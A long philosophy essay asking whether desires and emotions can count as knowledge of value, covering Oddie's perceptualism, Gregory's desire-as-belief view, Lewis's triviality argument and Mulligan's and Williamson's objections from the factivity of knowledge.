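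The newer argument avoids this mistake but does not rule out a rival explanation. Perhaps people first grasp a thing's value and then, if they are healthy and well brought up, come to want the thing. The connection between grasping the value and wanting the thing would not be chance, but it could fail. Oddie's account makes the connection stronger. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether anyone experiences something as good without wanting it at all.

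Oddie's third argument concerns the idea that something is good if and only if it is fitting to favour it. He takes a fitting attitude to be one that represents its object accurately, which means that favouring something must represent it as good. A fitting attitude can't simply be one that you ought to have, because if a demon threatens a catastrophe unless you admire him, perhaps you ought to admire him even though he isn't admirable.

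Imagine a world with happy egrets where nobody ever favours anything. That world has some degree of value, so some degree of favour or disfavour towards it must be fitting.

- If people could favour only what is actually so, nobody could favour this world, because by doing so they would show that it was not actual.
- If they had to *believe* that what they favour is actual, as people must when they delight in having won a race, they would have to believe that nobody favours anything while favouring something themselves.

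Wanting there to be such a world has neither problem. Oddie concludes that desire is the simplest candidate for the fitting response to goodness. Delight may still be the fitting response to what is delightful, but it cannot be the fitting response to goodness in general. A critic could reply that different good states call for different responses, and that no single attitude needs to fit them all.

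### Can a desire report on the world?

When a belief does not match the world, the belief should change, but when a desire does not, the world has to change. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. It seems to be a serious objection to perceptualism, because it is hard to see how a state that calls for a change in the world could also represent how the world is.

Stampe's wording suggests an answer. When a person wants something, it seems to them that it *would* be good for it to be so. Maria wants the children to have equal shares of bread, so it seems to her that equal shares would be good. It need not seem to her that the shares are already equal, so finding them unequal does not count against her desire. But if some of the children have already eaten and equal shares would be unfair, her desire is misleading. A desire to change how the bread is divided can therefore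 be right or wrong about the value of that change.

This answer requires a desire to represent something as good, but a rat that wants to get away from a cat may seem unable to do that. Oddie replies that people see many more shades of colour than they have concepts for, so an animal might experience something as good without having the concept of goodness. He also replies that goodness belongs to the *way* a desire presents its object. Looking at a ball and feeling it can present the same round shape in two ways. Similarly, seeing that a bowl is full presents its being full as a fact, while wanting it to be full presents its being full as good. This second reply makes perceptualism similar to the attitudinal theory of emotions, so it raises the same question of what a person could *know* through such an attitude alone.

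A further difficulty is that perception typically represents a person's actual surroundings, whereas desires typically concern what might happen (McCormack 2022). An experience is an awareness of something only if the experience's nature depends on the nature of that thing, and it is hard to see how a desire could depend on something merely possible. Oddie's claim that values affect people makes this problem more pressing, because the equal shares Maria wants do not exist and so cannot affect her. One could say that the badness of the actual sharing affects her, and that wanting equal shares is partly an aversion to that badness. This reply is less convincing for someone who is content at home but wants to visit Kyoto for the first time.

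### Near and distant goods

People often want incompatible things. If a desire is accurate only when it matches the value of its object, it may seem that whenever two people have opposite preferences, at least one of them must be misperceiving something. Oddie (2014), in *Thinking Globally, Acting Locally*, replies that experience always has a perspective. Suppose Dom stands near one of two equally large objects and Eric stands near the other. To each of them the nearer object looks larger, and neither is misperceiving its size.

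Oddie thinks people can also be at different distances from a value. The suffering of people you love is close, and that of strangers is further away. He imagines that your daughter and a stranger are in equally severe pain and that there is only one dose of morphine.

Consider a version with two mothers, Anna and Beth, who do not know each other. Each has a child in pain, and each child's pain has a badness of 10. Suppose that how bad a pain seems to someone is its badness divided by its distance from her. Each mother is at distance 1 from her own child and distance 5 from the other's. (Oddie gives no such formula, and the numbers are only an illustration.)

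| | Actual badness | How bad it seems to Anna | How bad it seems to Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain of Anna's child | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Pain of Beth's child | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Anna and Beth each want the morphine for their own child, but they can still agree that the two pains are equally bad, because that is a belief and their preferences are appearances. Perspective does not excuse every preference, though. If the pain of Beth's child had a badness of 60, it would seem to Anna like 12, and she would want Beth's child to have the morphine. If that pain did not matter to Anna at all, she would be missing something, however distant the child was from her.

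The comparison with sight has two weaknesses. First, we can measure how far away a tower is without relying on how tall it looks, but it is unclear how to measure someone's distance from a value except by how much they care. Second, if caring is the only measure, a bigot's indifference to foreigners would show only that the bigot is far from the value. Oddie admits that "distance" is somewhat metaphorical. He offers an alternative on which people want to have certain properties, so two skiers who each want to win the gold medal want the same thing. Anna and Beth likewise both want to be a mother whose child gets relief, so their preferences agree without anyone measuring distances, although they still cannot both get the morphine.

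The other weakness concerns action. Someone who needs the taller of two ladders corrects for distance rather than taking the nearer one because it looks taller. If Anna's preference were only an effect of perspective, it seems she should correct for it too and perhaps toss a coin. Oddie thinks we cannot fittingly criticise people for acting on fitting preferences, but the comparison with sight does not establish this. Hazlett (2018), in *The guise of the good and the problem of partiality*, proposes instead that special concern for oneself and those close to one is a kind of illusion. This explains why a person might need to correct for it, but it also implies that many ordinary desires are misperceptions.

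### Wanting the bad and not wanting the good

Döring and Eker point out that someone may want to tell a joke while knowing that telling it would be bad. Perceptualists can easily reply that telling the joke can seem good to the person even though they judge that it isn't, just as the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal to people who know they are the same length. The same reply applies to someone who wants to watch a film without having formed any opinion of its merits.

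Milton's Satan, who says "Evil, be thou my good", is harder to explain. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Oddie allows Satan to want what he *believes* to be evil, but not what he *experiences* as evil, except in the sense that he has conflicting desires. The reviewer finds this awkward and suggests a weaker claim, that wanting something is *typically* experiencing it as good. Desires could then still be evidence of value, but Oddie could no longer say that a desire simply is an experience of value. Someone would also have to explain how a person can want something without experiencing it as good.

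Lauria and Deonna describe the opposite case, in which a clinically depressed Othello represents Desdemona's well-being as good but, because of his depression, does not want her to fare well. Perceptualists can say that he believes her well-being is good but that it no longer *appears* good to him, like someone who remembers that a garden is colourful while looking at it in the dark. This resembles the dispute over whether Maria still grasps injustice when she is too tired for indignation, and it is just as hard to settle from the description alone.

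They can also point out that on Oddie's view all desires are appearances of value, but there can be other appearances of value too. Othello might still experience Desdemona's well-being as good through some emotion. This reply is consistent with Oddie's view, but it weakens the argument about motivation. If something can appear good to someone who doesn't desire it, it is again unclear why grasping a value should move people.

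### Wanting what one already has

Since Plato, many philosophers have thought that people cannot want what they already have. A woman who wants to climb Mount Etna loses that desire once she has climbed it, but having climbed it may still seem good to her. So the desire seems to be different from the appearance of value.

Oddie replies by distinguishing a broad sense of "desire" from a narrower one. In the broad sense, to want something is to prefer that it be so rather than not, and this preference can survive a change of belief. In his example, Héloise is unsure whether God exists and hopes that he does. An argument convinces her that he exists, and she is deeply satisfied. Another then convinces her that he does not, and she is frustrated. All along, she prefers a world with God. Only her desire in the narrower, *prospective* sense ended when she first became convinced, because it requires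 uncertainty about whether the desired thing is so. The same distinction explains how people can wish Mozart had lived longer, since they have a preference that they know is frustrated.

This fits how people talk, because someone can say, "Things are exactly as I want them." It also makes desire less active than it first appeared. The climber who is glad to have reached the top has nothing left to do about it. If being moved by a value means being moved to *act*, then a desire in the broad sense is not enough to move her, and she must also think there is something she could still bring about.

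### Felt desires and dispositions

Perceptualism is most plausible for desires that people feel, such as a sudden craving for something sweet. Karl Schafer, who also compares desires with perceptions, describes such desires as coming upon us. They resemble sights and sounds in that nobody decides to have them. But Romeo wants Juliet to do well even when he is asleep, and nothing has to seem good to him then.

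Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, explain how the two kinds of desire are related. A person who wants something to be the case is disposed to feel attracted to that prospect, or averse to the prospect of its not being the case. These feelings give the person reasons to act because of what it is like to have them, and desires give reasons only insofar as they are dispositions to have such feelings. Romeo's desire for Juliet's happiness gives him reasons even while he is asleep, because he would feel attracted to the thought of her happiness if he were awake and considered it. Radioman's disposition gives him no reasons, because he is disposed only to turn knobs, not to feel anything.

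In *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, Shaw (2021) doubts that what matters about these feelings is how they feel, and looks instead to their function. The doubt is reasonable, because a pleasant feeling that happened to accompany Radioman's movements would not obviously give him a reason to make them. Smithies and Weiss might answer that he would have to feel attracted to *the radios being on*, which is more than having a pleasant feeling.

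In the later *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies analyses desiring something as being disposed to feel pleasure in it when one imagines it. This account suits desires for the future, because people can imagine what has not happened yet. It also ties desire closely to pleasure, which is a problem if people can want things without liking them.

If a desire is a disposition to feel, then the experience of value is the feeling of attraction, not the desire. Romeo could become acquainted with the value of Juliet's happiness when he feels attracted to the thought of it, but his desire would be knowledge only if it were also a way of *retaining* that acquaintance. His desire might do this if it grew out of an attraction he has already felt, just as someone who has tasted a good peach may go on knowing how good peaches are. But a man who has never felt the attraction, and would feel it if he stopped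 to think, already has the desire on this account, even though he does not yet seem to know anything about the value of what he wants.

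## Could a desire be a belief about what is good?

A much shorter argument that desires can be knowledge starts from the fact that beliefs can be. If some desires are beliefs, those desires could be knowledge too. Suppose Maria's desire to step in just is her belief that she has good reason to step in. If the belief is true, and she isn't right merely by luck, her desire is knowledge in the ordinary sense. This argument doesn't have to explain how people could perceive a value or become acquainted with one, but it does depend on whether a desire can be a belief.

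### Wanting as believing one has a reason

Gregory (2017), in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, argues that to want to do something is to believe that you have a normative reason to do it, meaning something that counts in favour of doing it. On this view, if you want to read Asimov's *Foundation* because you expect it to be fun, your desire to read it is your belief that you have a reason to. You need only believe you have some reason, which needn't be moral.

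The view that desires are beliefs about what is good would solve a puzzle about moral motivation. Many philosophers find it plausible that moral judgements are beliefs, that they can move people to act, and that only desires can do so. These claims seem to conflict, but they can all be true if some beliefs are desires. The view also explains why people can reason about what they want. Someone offered a spare plane ticket to China will think about the sights, the food and the weather, and may want to go as a result.

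Beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit, but Gregory thinks one state can have both if they concern different things. Maria's state of mind should change if she has no reason to step in, but if she has a reason and hasn't yet stepped in, her behavior should change instead.

In harder cases, people's desires do not seem to match their beliefs about reasons. Sally knows she has very good reasons to quit smoking, but she goes on smoking. Gregory thinks she does want to quit and lacks only the motivation. He compares desire to beer, which can make people drunk but does not always do so. Amy, a heroin addict, strongly craves a drug she believes she has very little reason to take. Gregory suggests that she may have a weak desire that motivates her too strongly, or that a compulsion rather than a desire drives her, or both. He also distinguishes feeling hungry from wanting to eat, since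 someone on a religious fast might feel hungry without wanting food.

The view implies that people have a great many desires. In *How verbal reports of desire may mislead*, Gregory accepts that you might have a slight desire to eat your car, for the iron. This is less absurd than it sounds, because we rarely mention desires that weak. His treatment of Amy is less convincing, since a craving for heroin seems to be an obvious example of a strong desire. These replies also protect the view by separating desires from cravings and bodily feelings, so even if the view is true, it does not show that a *felt* craving is ever knowledge.

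### Do desires respond to evidence as beliefs do?

Gregory thinks his view is better than the perceptualist one because desires respond to evidence and appearances do not. The trailer for *The King's Speech* made the film look excruciatingly dull, but reviewers and friends praised it, so he wanted to see it. The trailer for *Conan the Barbarian* looked thrilling, but he had heard that the film was terrible and didn't much want to go. In both cases his desire followed his belief about the film, not the impression the trailer gave. By contrast, being told that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal in length does not make them look equal.

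McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, replies that this exaggerates how well desires respond to evidence. You might want a third cup of coffee while believing that you won't enjoy it and it will make you feel sick. Beliefs sometimes survive strong evidence against them too, but we regard that as unusual, whereas we don't expect people to stop wanting something as soon as they learn it's no good. If desires were simply beliefs about reasons, it would be hard to explain why we expect them to respond so much less to evidence.

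Gregory could answer that beliefs about reasons are especially prone to irrationality. But if so, McCormack says, desires should be no more stubborn than other beliefs about reasons, and they seem to be more stubborn. Gregory could add that the motivation in a desire makes it stubborn, but he would then need a separate account of how reasoning controls motivation, which was one of the things his view was meant to explain.

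McCormack also has an explanation of why desires respond to evidence. Whether a person wants something depends on how they picture it. If you remember that you just brushed your teeth, you imagine the coffee tasting of mint, and it may stop seeming good. Ordinary perception can change in a similar way. Giulia sees round-leaved saplings and tall, long-leaved trees as different kinds of tree. After a friend explains that this eucalyptus changes its leaves as it grows, she comes to *see* the saplings as young versions of the tall trees.

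This weakens Gregory's argument from the films, because praise from friends may change how a person imagines the evening. But some desires could still be beliefs. A person who wants to catch a train may feel no attraction to it, and the desire usually disappears as soon as the person learns that the train isn't running. That desire is a much more promising candidate for a belief than the coffee drinker's.

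### Lewis's argument

In *Desire as belief* (1988), David Lewis raised a more technical objection, which Gregory leaves for another occasion. Lewis was defending the idea, associated with Hume, that only desires move people to act. He imagines that you belong to a department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your affable old friend. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy, and you reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe it would be good. Hume's opponents would say that a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold, and that wanting to hire the best philosopher is a cold one.

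But perhaps that cold desire just *is* the belief that hiring Meane would be good. To test this idea, Lewis turned to decision theory, which represents a rational person's beliefs by probabilities and their desires by numerical values. Let A be the proposition that the children get equal shares of bread, and let G be the proposition that it would be good for them to get equal shares. V(A) is how strongly Maria desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(G) is how confident she is of G. According to the thesis Lewis attacked, a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good:

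V(A) = P(G)

This has to hold whatever evidence Maria has, since otherwise new evidence could separate her desire from the belief.

Lewis also relied on the claim that learning that something you want is so doesn't change how much you value it. In the decision theory he used, the value of A is an average of the values of the different ways A could come about, weighted by how likely each would be if A were true. Suppose you would value a concert at 1 if the soloist plays well and 0 if she plays badly, and you think there is a 70% chance that she will play well if the concert goes ahead. The value of the concert to you is 0.7. Learning that the concert is going ahead doesn't change the 70%, so it doesn't change the value either.

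Now suppose Maria learns A. Her confidence in G becomes P(G given A), the confidence she already had in G on the supposition that A is true. By the thesis, V(A) must now equal P(G given A). But learning A has not changed V(A), which equaled P(G) before she learned A. So the thesis is true only if P(G) always equals P(G given A).

Some evidence breaks this equality. Suppose Maria thinks A and G are unrelated and gives each a probability of 1/2. A reliable friend then tells her only that at least one of them is true. She rules out both being false and raises the probabilities of the remaining possibilities in proportion, as the standard Bayesian rule requires.

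| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares happen and would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Equal shares happen and would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Equal shares do not happen but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Equal shares do not happen and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| **P(G)** | **1/2** | **2/3** |
| **P(G given A)** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

P(G) rises to 2/3 because equal shares would be good in two of the three remaining possibilities. P(G given A) is still 1/2, because the friend has ruled out only a possibility in which A is false. By the thesis, Maria's desire now has a strength of 2/3. If she then sees the children get equal shares, her confidence in G will fall to 1/2 and her desire must fall with it, even though learning A was not supposed to change her desire.

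The gap can be much wider. If A and G each began with a probability of 1/10, the friend's remark would raise P(G) to about 0.53 and leave P(G given A) at 0.1. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that this is why requiring desire and belief to be only roughly equal does not help.

### What to give up

Lewis concluded that the thesis is false. But his argument also assumes that learning A never changes V(A), that Maria can learn what her friend told her and nothing more, and that G is the same proposition throughout. Philosophers have questioned all these assumptions, and some have proposed a different thesis.

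In *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989), Huw Price defended a version in which the strength of a desire matches P(G given A) instead of P(G). Maria's desire then has a strength of 1/2 before her friend's remark, after it, and when she sees the equal shares, so there is no contradiction. The two probabilities can also differ in everyday cases. If the woman handing out the bread knows the children well, her choice of equal shares would be evidence that they are good. Maria might then be more confident that equal shares are good given that they happen than she is without assuming that they happen.

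Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis's reply to Price. Lewis thought Price's version amounts to saying that all rational people's desires aim at a single objective good. Two rational people with the same evidence and the same initial probabilities could then never want different things. Lewis did not try to refute this view, but he thought it was the wrong way to oppose Hume. Campbell suggests that Price could avoid this result by letting the standard of goodness vary from person to person. A philosopher who thinks desires can be knowledge of objective value might accept the single standard. For such a philosopher, a more serious problem with Price's version is that after her friend's remark, Maria's desire no longer matches her belief that equal shares would be good, which then has a strength of 2/3.

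Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, separate questions of fact from questions of value. If Maria's beliefs about what will happen are independent of her beliefs about what would be good, and she learns only about what will happen, then P(G) always equals P(G given A) and her desire can match both. Her friend's remark breaks the equality because it mixes fact and value. Bradley and List accept that people cannot always keep the two apart. But when A is evidence for or against G, they see no reason why learning A should leave the desire unchanged. After her friend's remark, seeing the equal shares makes Maria less confident that they are good, so it isn't surprising if she favours them less. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, similarly doubts that every proposition can rationally be learned by itself.

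Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis was using, gives another reason to think that learning A can change V(A). Jeffrey's values are often understood as measuring how welcome a piece of news would be. If you are almost sure that you will survive the day, the news that you will is hardly exciting. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2016) shows that on Jeffrey's usual scale, the value of anything moves towards the neutral point as you become certain of it. This suits the narrow kind of desire that ends once a person has what they want, but not the broader preference that Oddie thinks can continue afterwards. It also makes the thesis less natural, because people do not become less sure that survival is good as they become more sure of surviving. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that only the numbers on the scale change, not the ranking of outcomes.

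Oddie thinks that a desire is a way of something's seeming good, not a belief. Lewis's argument still matters to him because he thinks that a well-functioning person wants things exactly as much as she believes them to be good. If Lewis is right, a person who achieves this match may lose it as soon as she learns something new. Oddie and others have suggested avoiding the problem with *causal* decision theory, in which the value of an action depends on what it would bring about. Byrne and Hájek (1997) also discuss this approach in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*.

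In one example, a clear box contains $1,000 and an opaque box is either empty or contains $1 million. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has put the million in only if it predicted that you would take the opaque box alone. If you think there is a 50% chance that the million is there, taking both boxes is worth $501,000 on average. But if you learn that you will take both, you will be almost certain that the opaque box is empty, and the value falls to little more than $1,000. So in causal decision theory, learning A *can* change the value of A. Williams argues that this does not easily avoid the contradiction, because a similar one arises for people who know the objective chances. One formulation of causal decision theory avoids this similar contradiction, but Williams rejects that formulation on other grounds.

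Hájek and Pettit instead let the content of "good" depend on the person's state of mind. On a simple subjectivist view, for example, "equal shares would be good" means "I approve of equal shares". When Maria's friend speaks to her, her state of mind changes, and the words may then express a different proposition whose probability still matches her desire. Lewis thought this defence too easy, since nothing makes the new proposition a claim about objective goodness. It is also hard to see how Maria and someone else disagree if she is reporting approval and the other person is reporting disapproval. Hájek and Pettit reply that if people assume their minds work alike, a difference in approval is a sign that somebody has gone wrong. But on the simple subjectivist view, Maria's desire is a belief about what she approves of, so it might be knowledge of her own attitude, but not of a value that exists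 independently of it.

### Strong desires and confident beliefs

The thesis that V(A) = P(G) also has a simpler problem. How strongly people want something depends on *how good* they think it is, as well as on how sure they are that it is good. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine that two equally dear friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. Suppose you are 95% confident that it would be good to save Ann. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving Ann alone, but you can't be 190% confident that it would be good.

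Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, therefore proposed that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, the average of the different degrees of goodness that might result. Saving both friends can then count for about twice as much. Broome thinks that Hume's followers and opponents can both accept this proposal. But Nissan-Rozen, in *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, shows that, except in trivial cases, it conflicts with three other conditions that seem reasonable. Expected goodness also summarises many beliefs, so a desire that matches it need not be any one of them.

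A desire could also match a belief without being that belief. Stefánsson and Bradley treat the thesis as a claim about what rationality requires, and a follower of Hume could accept it while holding that desires and beliefs are separate states. So even a complete answer to Lewis would not show that any desire is knowledge. If his other assumptions hold, his theorem rules out only a general rule connecting the strength of every rational desire with confidence in a fixed proposition about goodness, which leaves open whether some desires are knowledge.

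The theorem also causes no trouble for someone who is completely certain that A is good. If P(G) is 1, then P(G given A) is also 1, as long as A has some chance of being true, and ordinary evidence cannot make the two differ. If knowledge required certainty, Lewis's contradiction could never arise when a person knows that something is good. But people seem to know many things without being completely certain of them, so the difficulty remains.

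Lewis attacked the thesis that we desire something exactly as much as we are confident that it is good. Gregory's view is different, because it says that a desire is a belief that one has some reason to do something. A strong desire might then be a belief that one has a strong reason. Gregory would still have to explain how the strength of a desire should change with new evidence, and Lewis extended his argument to versions of the thesis with degrees of goodness. But the theorem does not by itself refute the claim that Maria's desire to step in is her belief that she has a reason to.

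If Gregory is right, a desire can be knowledge that one has a reason to do something, but it may not involve acquaintance with any value. When he wanted to see *The King's Speech* because his friends recommended it, he may well have known that he had a reason to see it, but he had to watch the film to find out what was good about it.

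## Does the fact that desires and feelings can be mistaken rule them out?

A desire that is a belief can be false, and a desire that is an experience of value can be an illusion. Emotions go wrong too, as when someone fears a house spider. But nobody can know something that isn't so, and this suggests a short argument against everyone who thinks that desires or feelings can be knowledge:

1. Anyone who knows that something is good or bad is right about it.
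2. People fear harmless things and want bad things.
3. So fear and desire are not knowledge.

The moral philosopher Bernard Williams listed the things in a person's mind that can lead them to act, including desires, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and projects. Mulligan argues that desires and emotions can be inappropriate, and loyalties can be misguided, but knowledge "is never wrong, incorrect or misguided". Mulligan concludes that the things on the list typically involve knowledge but are not knowledge themselves.

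The first premise is widely accepted. Williamson (2015), in *Knowledge and belief*, points out that people once believed the earth was flat, and believed they knew it, but did not know it. Yet spectators may say they "knew" the home team would lose, even though it came back to win in the final seconds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Hazlett takes such remarks as evidence that "know" is not factive, but most epistemologists treat them as exaggeration. Even if Hazlett is right, a defender of affective knowledge would gain little, since "knowledge" of value that could be false would be much less interesting.

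### From some mistakes to no knowledge

The argument's conclusion does not follow. If some fears are mistaken, those fears are not knowledge, but others might be. The same argument would show that no belief is knowledge, because some beliefs are false. Yet on the traditional account, some beliefs are knowledge, namely those that are true and meet the other conditions for knowledge.

One might reply that even a fitting fear *could* have been mistaken. Sam is afraid of a dangerous dog, but he would have been just as afraid if the dog were harmless and its owner had taught it to bare its teeth as a trick. The same is true of beliefs. On the traditional account, a belief that could have been mistaken can still be knowledge, roughly as a man who could have stayed single can still be a husband.

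Mulligan can resist the comparison because he denies that any belief is knowledge. In his view, belief is a reaction to what a person has come to know or seems to have come to know. His reason for the denial is that belief, unlike knowledge, has a negative counterpart, disbelief. So even for him, the possibility of error is not what rules out belief.

### Mulligan's schema

The definition Mulligan gives his opponents already allows for the fact that knowledge is never mistaken. It has one condition on the world and one on the person, as justified true belief does. He also gives a version for acquaintance.

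| What the person has | Condition on the world | Condition on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that *p* | *p* | justifiably believes that *p* |
| Affective acquaintance with the value of a thing | the thing is valuable | appropriately favours the thing |
| Affective knowledge that it is valuable that *p* | it is valuable that *p* | appropriately favours *p* |
| Knowledge through desire that it is valuable that *p* | it is valuable that *p* | appropriately desires that *p* |

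Maria's case needs a negative version. She affectively knows that the sharing is unjust if and only if it is unjust and she is appropriately indignant at it. If the sharing is fair because the children with less bread have already eaten, she may be just as indignant, but she does not know that it is unjust, because it isn't. We have to test each case of indignation separately, so a case that fails does not count against those that pass.

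Mulligan gives other reasons for rejecting these definitions. He objects that emotions and desires are reactions and are positive or negative, whereas he thinks knowledge is not a reaction and is neither positive nor negative. He does also require that we be able to report affective knowledge with a factive verb. "Sam fears the dog" does not qualify, since it can be true when the dog is harmless. But "Sam believes that it is raining" is not factive either, and on the traditional account the belief it reports may still be knowledge.

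### What must "appropriately" exclude?

The word "appropriately" is a bigger problem. Suppose Maria has eaten nothing since breakfast and is in a foul mood. She has just been indignant at a cyclist, a slow pedestrian and a man laughing into his phone. Then she sees the woman handing out bread and is indignant at that too. The sharing is unjust, but Maria would have been just as indignant at equal shares, so she does not seem to know that it is unjust.

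If "appropriately" meant only "fittingly", hungry Maria would know that the sharing was unjust, and someone who fears every dog would know that a dangerous dog was dangerous. Affective knowledge would then be no better than a lucky guess.

Maria has good grounds for indignation, since she can see that the shares are unequal and the children equally needy. But her indignation also has to come from what makes the sharing unjust, not from her empty stomach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in which Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then concludes that it is dangerous from seeing a black cat cross the street. Ingrid has good reason to believe this, but that is not why she believes it.

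We can check this by asking what else would have made Maria indignant. Deonna and Teroni suggest such a test for anger. Jane gets angry when someone steps on her foot. She would also have been angry if someone had pushed her around or pried into her emails, but not if she had realised that the person stepped on her foot by accident, or if they had apologised immediately. This pattern suggests that her anger is a response to being offended and not just to having a sore foot. On a normal day, Maria might likewise be indignant if the woman gave out blankets unequally, but not if the children with less bread had already eaten. But when she is hungry and irritable, she is indignant at everything.

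Hunger does not always have this effect. Deonna and Teroni point out that what looks like bias can be alertness, as when fear makes someone walking home late at night notice real threats. Maria might be so hungry that she watches closely how much bread each child gets, and so notices an injustice she would usually have missed. If she would have stayed calm had the shares been equal, then she isn't right by luck, even though she noticed the injustice because she was hungry.

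"Appropriately" should not exclude too much, either. An emotion may be correct about a value and still be unkind. Massin (2021), in *The reactive theory of emotions*, discusses Schadenfreude, pleasure at someone else's misfortune, which he thinks people feel because the misfortune seems good *for them*. If a rival's illness does help your career, your pleasure at it is correct in his sense, though he leaves open whether it is ethical. If "appropriately" meant "in a morally decent way", your pleasure could not be knowledge, even though it might be correct about what is good for you.

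Finally, an emotion can have the right grounds and still be correct only by luck. For example, you might fear a dog because a neighbour, who has confused it with another dog, says it is dangerous, and it happens to be dangerous too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a well-known example of a belief that is true by luck. Henry drives through a county full of barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes that it is one. His belief is true and justified, but it does not seem to be knowledge.

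Similarly, suppose a drama school has filled Maria's street with well-fed actors who pretend to be needy children receiving unequal shares of bread. Maria, who has had a good lunch and knows nothing about the actors, happens to stop at the only real case. Her indignation is fitting and responds to the unequal shares, but she could easily have stopped at one of the fakes. The definition needs to exclude this case too, and saying that "appropriately" means "in the way that knowledge requires" doesn't help. So Mulligan's opponents lack a complete account of affective knowledge. But there is no widely accepted account of how to exclude luck for belief either, so this problem is not special to feelings.

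### Knowledge as a state of its own

Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, compares knowing, which he considers a basic state of mind, with being red. Anything red is coloured, but the only thing we can add to being coloured to get being red is redness itself. Similarly, a person who knows something may always believe it, even though knowing is not believing plus some further ingredient. Williamson thinks that believing *truly* that it is raining is a combination of a state of mind and the weather, and so is not itself a state of mind.

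This view allows a stronger version of the objection:

1. Knowing is a state of mind that people can be in only when they are right.
2. Fear and desire are states of mind that people can be in when they are wrong.
3. So neither fear nor desire is the state of knowing.

This argument is valid, because it compares the states themselves. The defender can no longer appeal to the comparison with belief, since on Williamson's view believing is not the state of knowing either. Mulligan's schema doesn't help, because adding a real injustice to Maria's indignation gives us a feeling and a fact about the street, much as we earlier got a belief and a fact about the weather.

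A defender can reply that the word "indignation" covers two states. In one, Maria's feeling grasps an injustice, and in the other it only seems to. The two may feel exactly alike to her, but only the first is knowledge. The second premise would then be true of indignation in general but not of the first state.

Williamson's own argument supports part of this reply, because he thinks that people can be in different states of mind without being able to tell them apart. He imagines a well-informed citizen who has not yet heard that President Lincoln has just been assassinated. The citizen used to know that Lincoln was President, but now he only believes it, and he is in no position to notice the change. People can also misjudge their feelings. A man may think he doesn't care who wins a match until his disappointment at the result shows that he was hoping for a different one. So even if Maria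 cannot tell whether she is grasping an injustice through her feeling or only seems to be, there may still be a difference.

Williamson uses the same point against an argument for scepticism. The sceptic argues that a person's true belief is not knowledge because the person could have been in the same state of mind if the belief had been false. Williamson answers that the sceptic has shown only that the person could not tell the difference. Anyone who accepts this answer should not dismiss affective knowledge merely because mistaken indignation feels the same as correct indignation.

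However, the two-states reply shows only that affective knowledge is possible. Indignation could still be the same state whether or not there is an injustice. To show otherwise, a defender has to explain how an injustice could make a difference to what kind of feeling Maria has. The case of Hungry Maria makes this harder, because there is a real injustice in front of her but her indignation is not knowledge of it. The mere presence of an injustice therefore cannot make the difference. Williamson would not expect anyone to define the difference in simpler terms, but without some explanation it is hard to say which feelings are knowledge.

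The difference could also lie outside the indignation. Mulligan agrees that people sometimes really feel an injustice and sometimes only seem to, but he thinks Maria's indignation is a reaction to whichever of these states she is in. On his view, she may be unable to tell the two states apart, but neither of them is her indignation.

### "She regrets that he left"

The way people talk about feelings might provide evidence that some feelings are factive. Williamson points out that "she felt that the bone was broken" can be true when the bone is intact, since it means roughly that she had an intuition. But "she could feel that the bone was broken" is true only if the bone was broken, and it means roughly that she knew this by touch. "Maria could feel that the sharing was unjust" seems to work the same way. This is weak evidence for affective knowledge, though, because the sentence may mean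 only that Maria could tell the sharing was unjust, not that she could tell *by being indignant*.

Williamson also thinks that people need the relevant concepts to have a factive attitude of this kind. Someone who has never heard of chess can see Olga playing chess but cannot see *that* she is playing chess. If Williamson is right, a toddler who is afraid of a dog but has no concept of danger does not know *that* the dog is dangerous, and is at most acquainted with the danger.

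Regret may seem a better example of a factive emotion, and Williamson lists it among the factive attitudes, along with perceiving and remembering. Paul can regret that Julie did not come only if she did not come. But as Massin points out, his regret may still be incorrect, because her absence may not be regrettable.

We therefore need to ask two questions about any report of an emotion or desire.

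| Report | Must what it is about be so? | Must the matching value be there? |
|---|---|---|
| She regrets that he left | Yes | No |
| She fears that the dam will break | No | No |
| She wants the children to have equal shares | No | No |
| She felt the injustice of the sharing | Yes | Yes |

Only the last column matters for knowledge of value. A villager who fears that the dam will break may be wrong about the dam but right that its breaking would be terrible. Likewise, Maria's desire for the children to have equal shares is not a mistake about value just because their shares are unequal. Unfulfilled desires and fears that never come true therefore don't support the objection.

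Williamson proposes that knowing is the most general factive state. If he is right, anyone who sees or remembers that something is so knows it, and the same would seem to apply to anyone who regrets it. *Has Williamson's Claim that Knowledge Is the most General Factive Mental State...* (2021) discusses two kinds of attack on this proposal. Some critics look for factive states that are not knowledge, and others for factive states that do not involve belief.

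Regret might be a factive state that is not knowledge. Suppose the woman sees that her lodger's coat is gone and concludes that he has left. The coat is in fact at the cleaner's, but he has left. It seems natural to say that she regrets that he left, although she doesn't know that he did. Williamson could deny that she regrets it. Either way, the dispute is about whether she knows that he left, not whether she knows that his leaving was bad.

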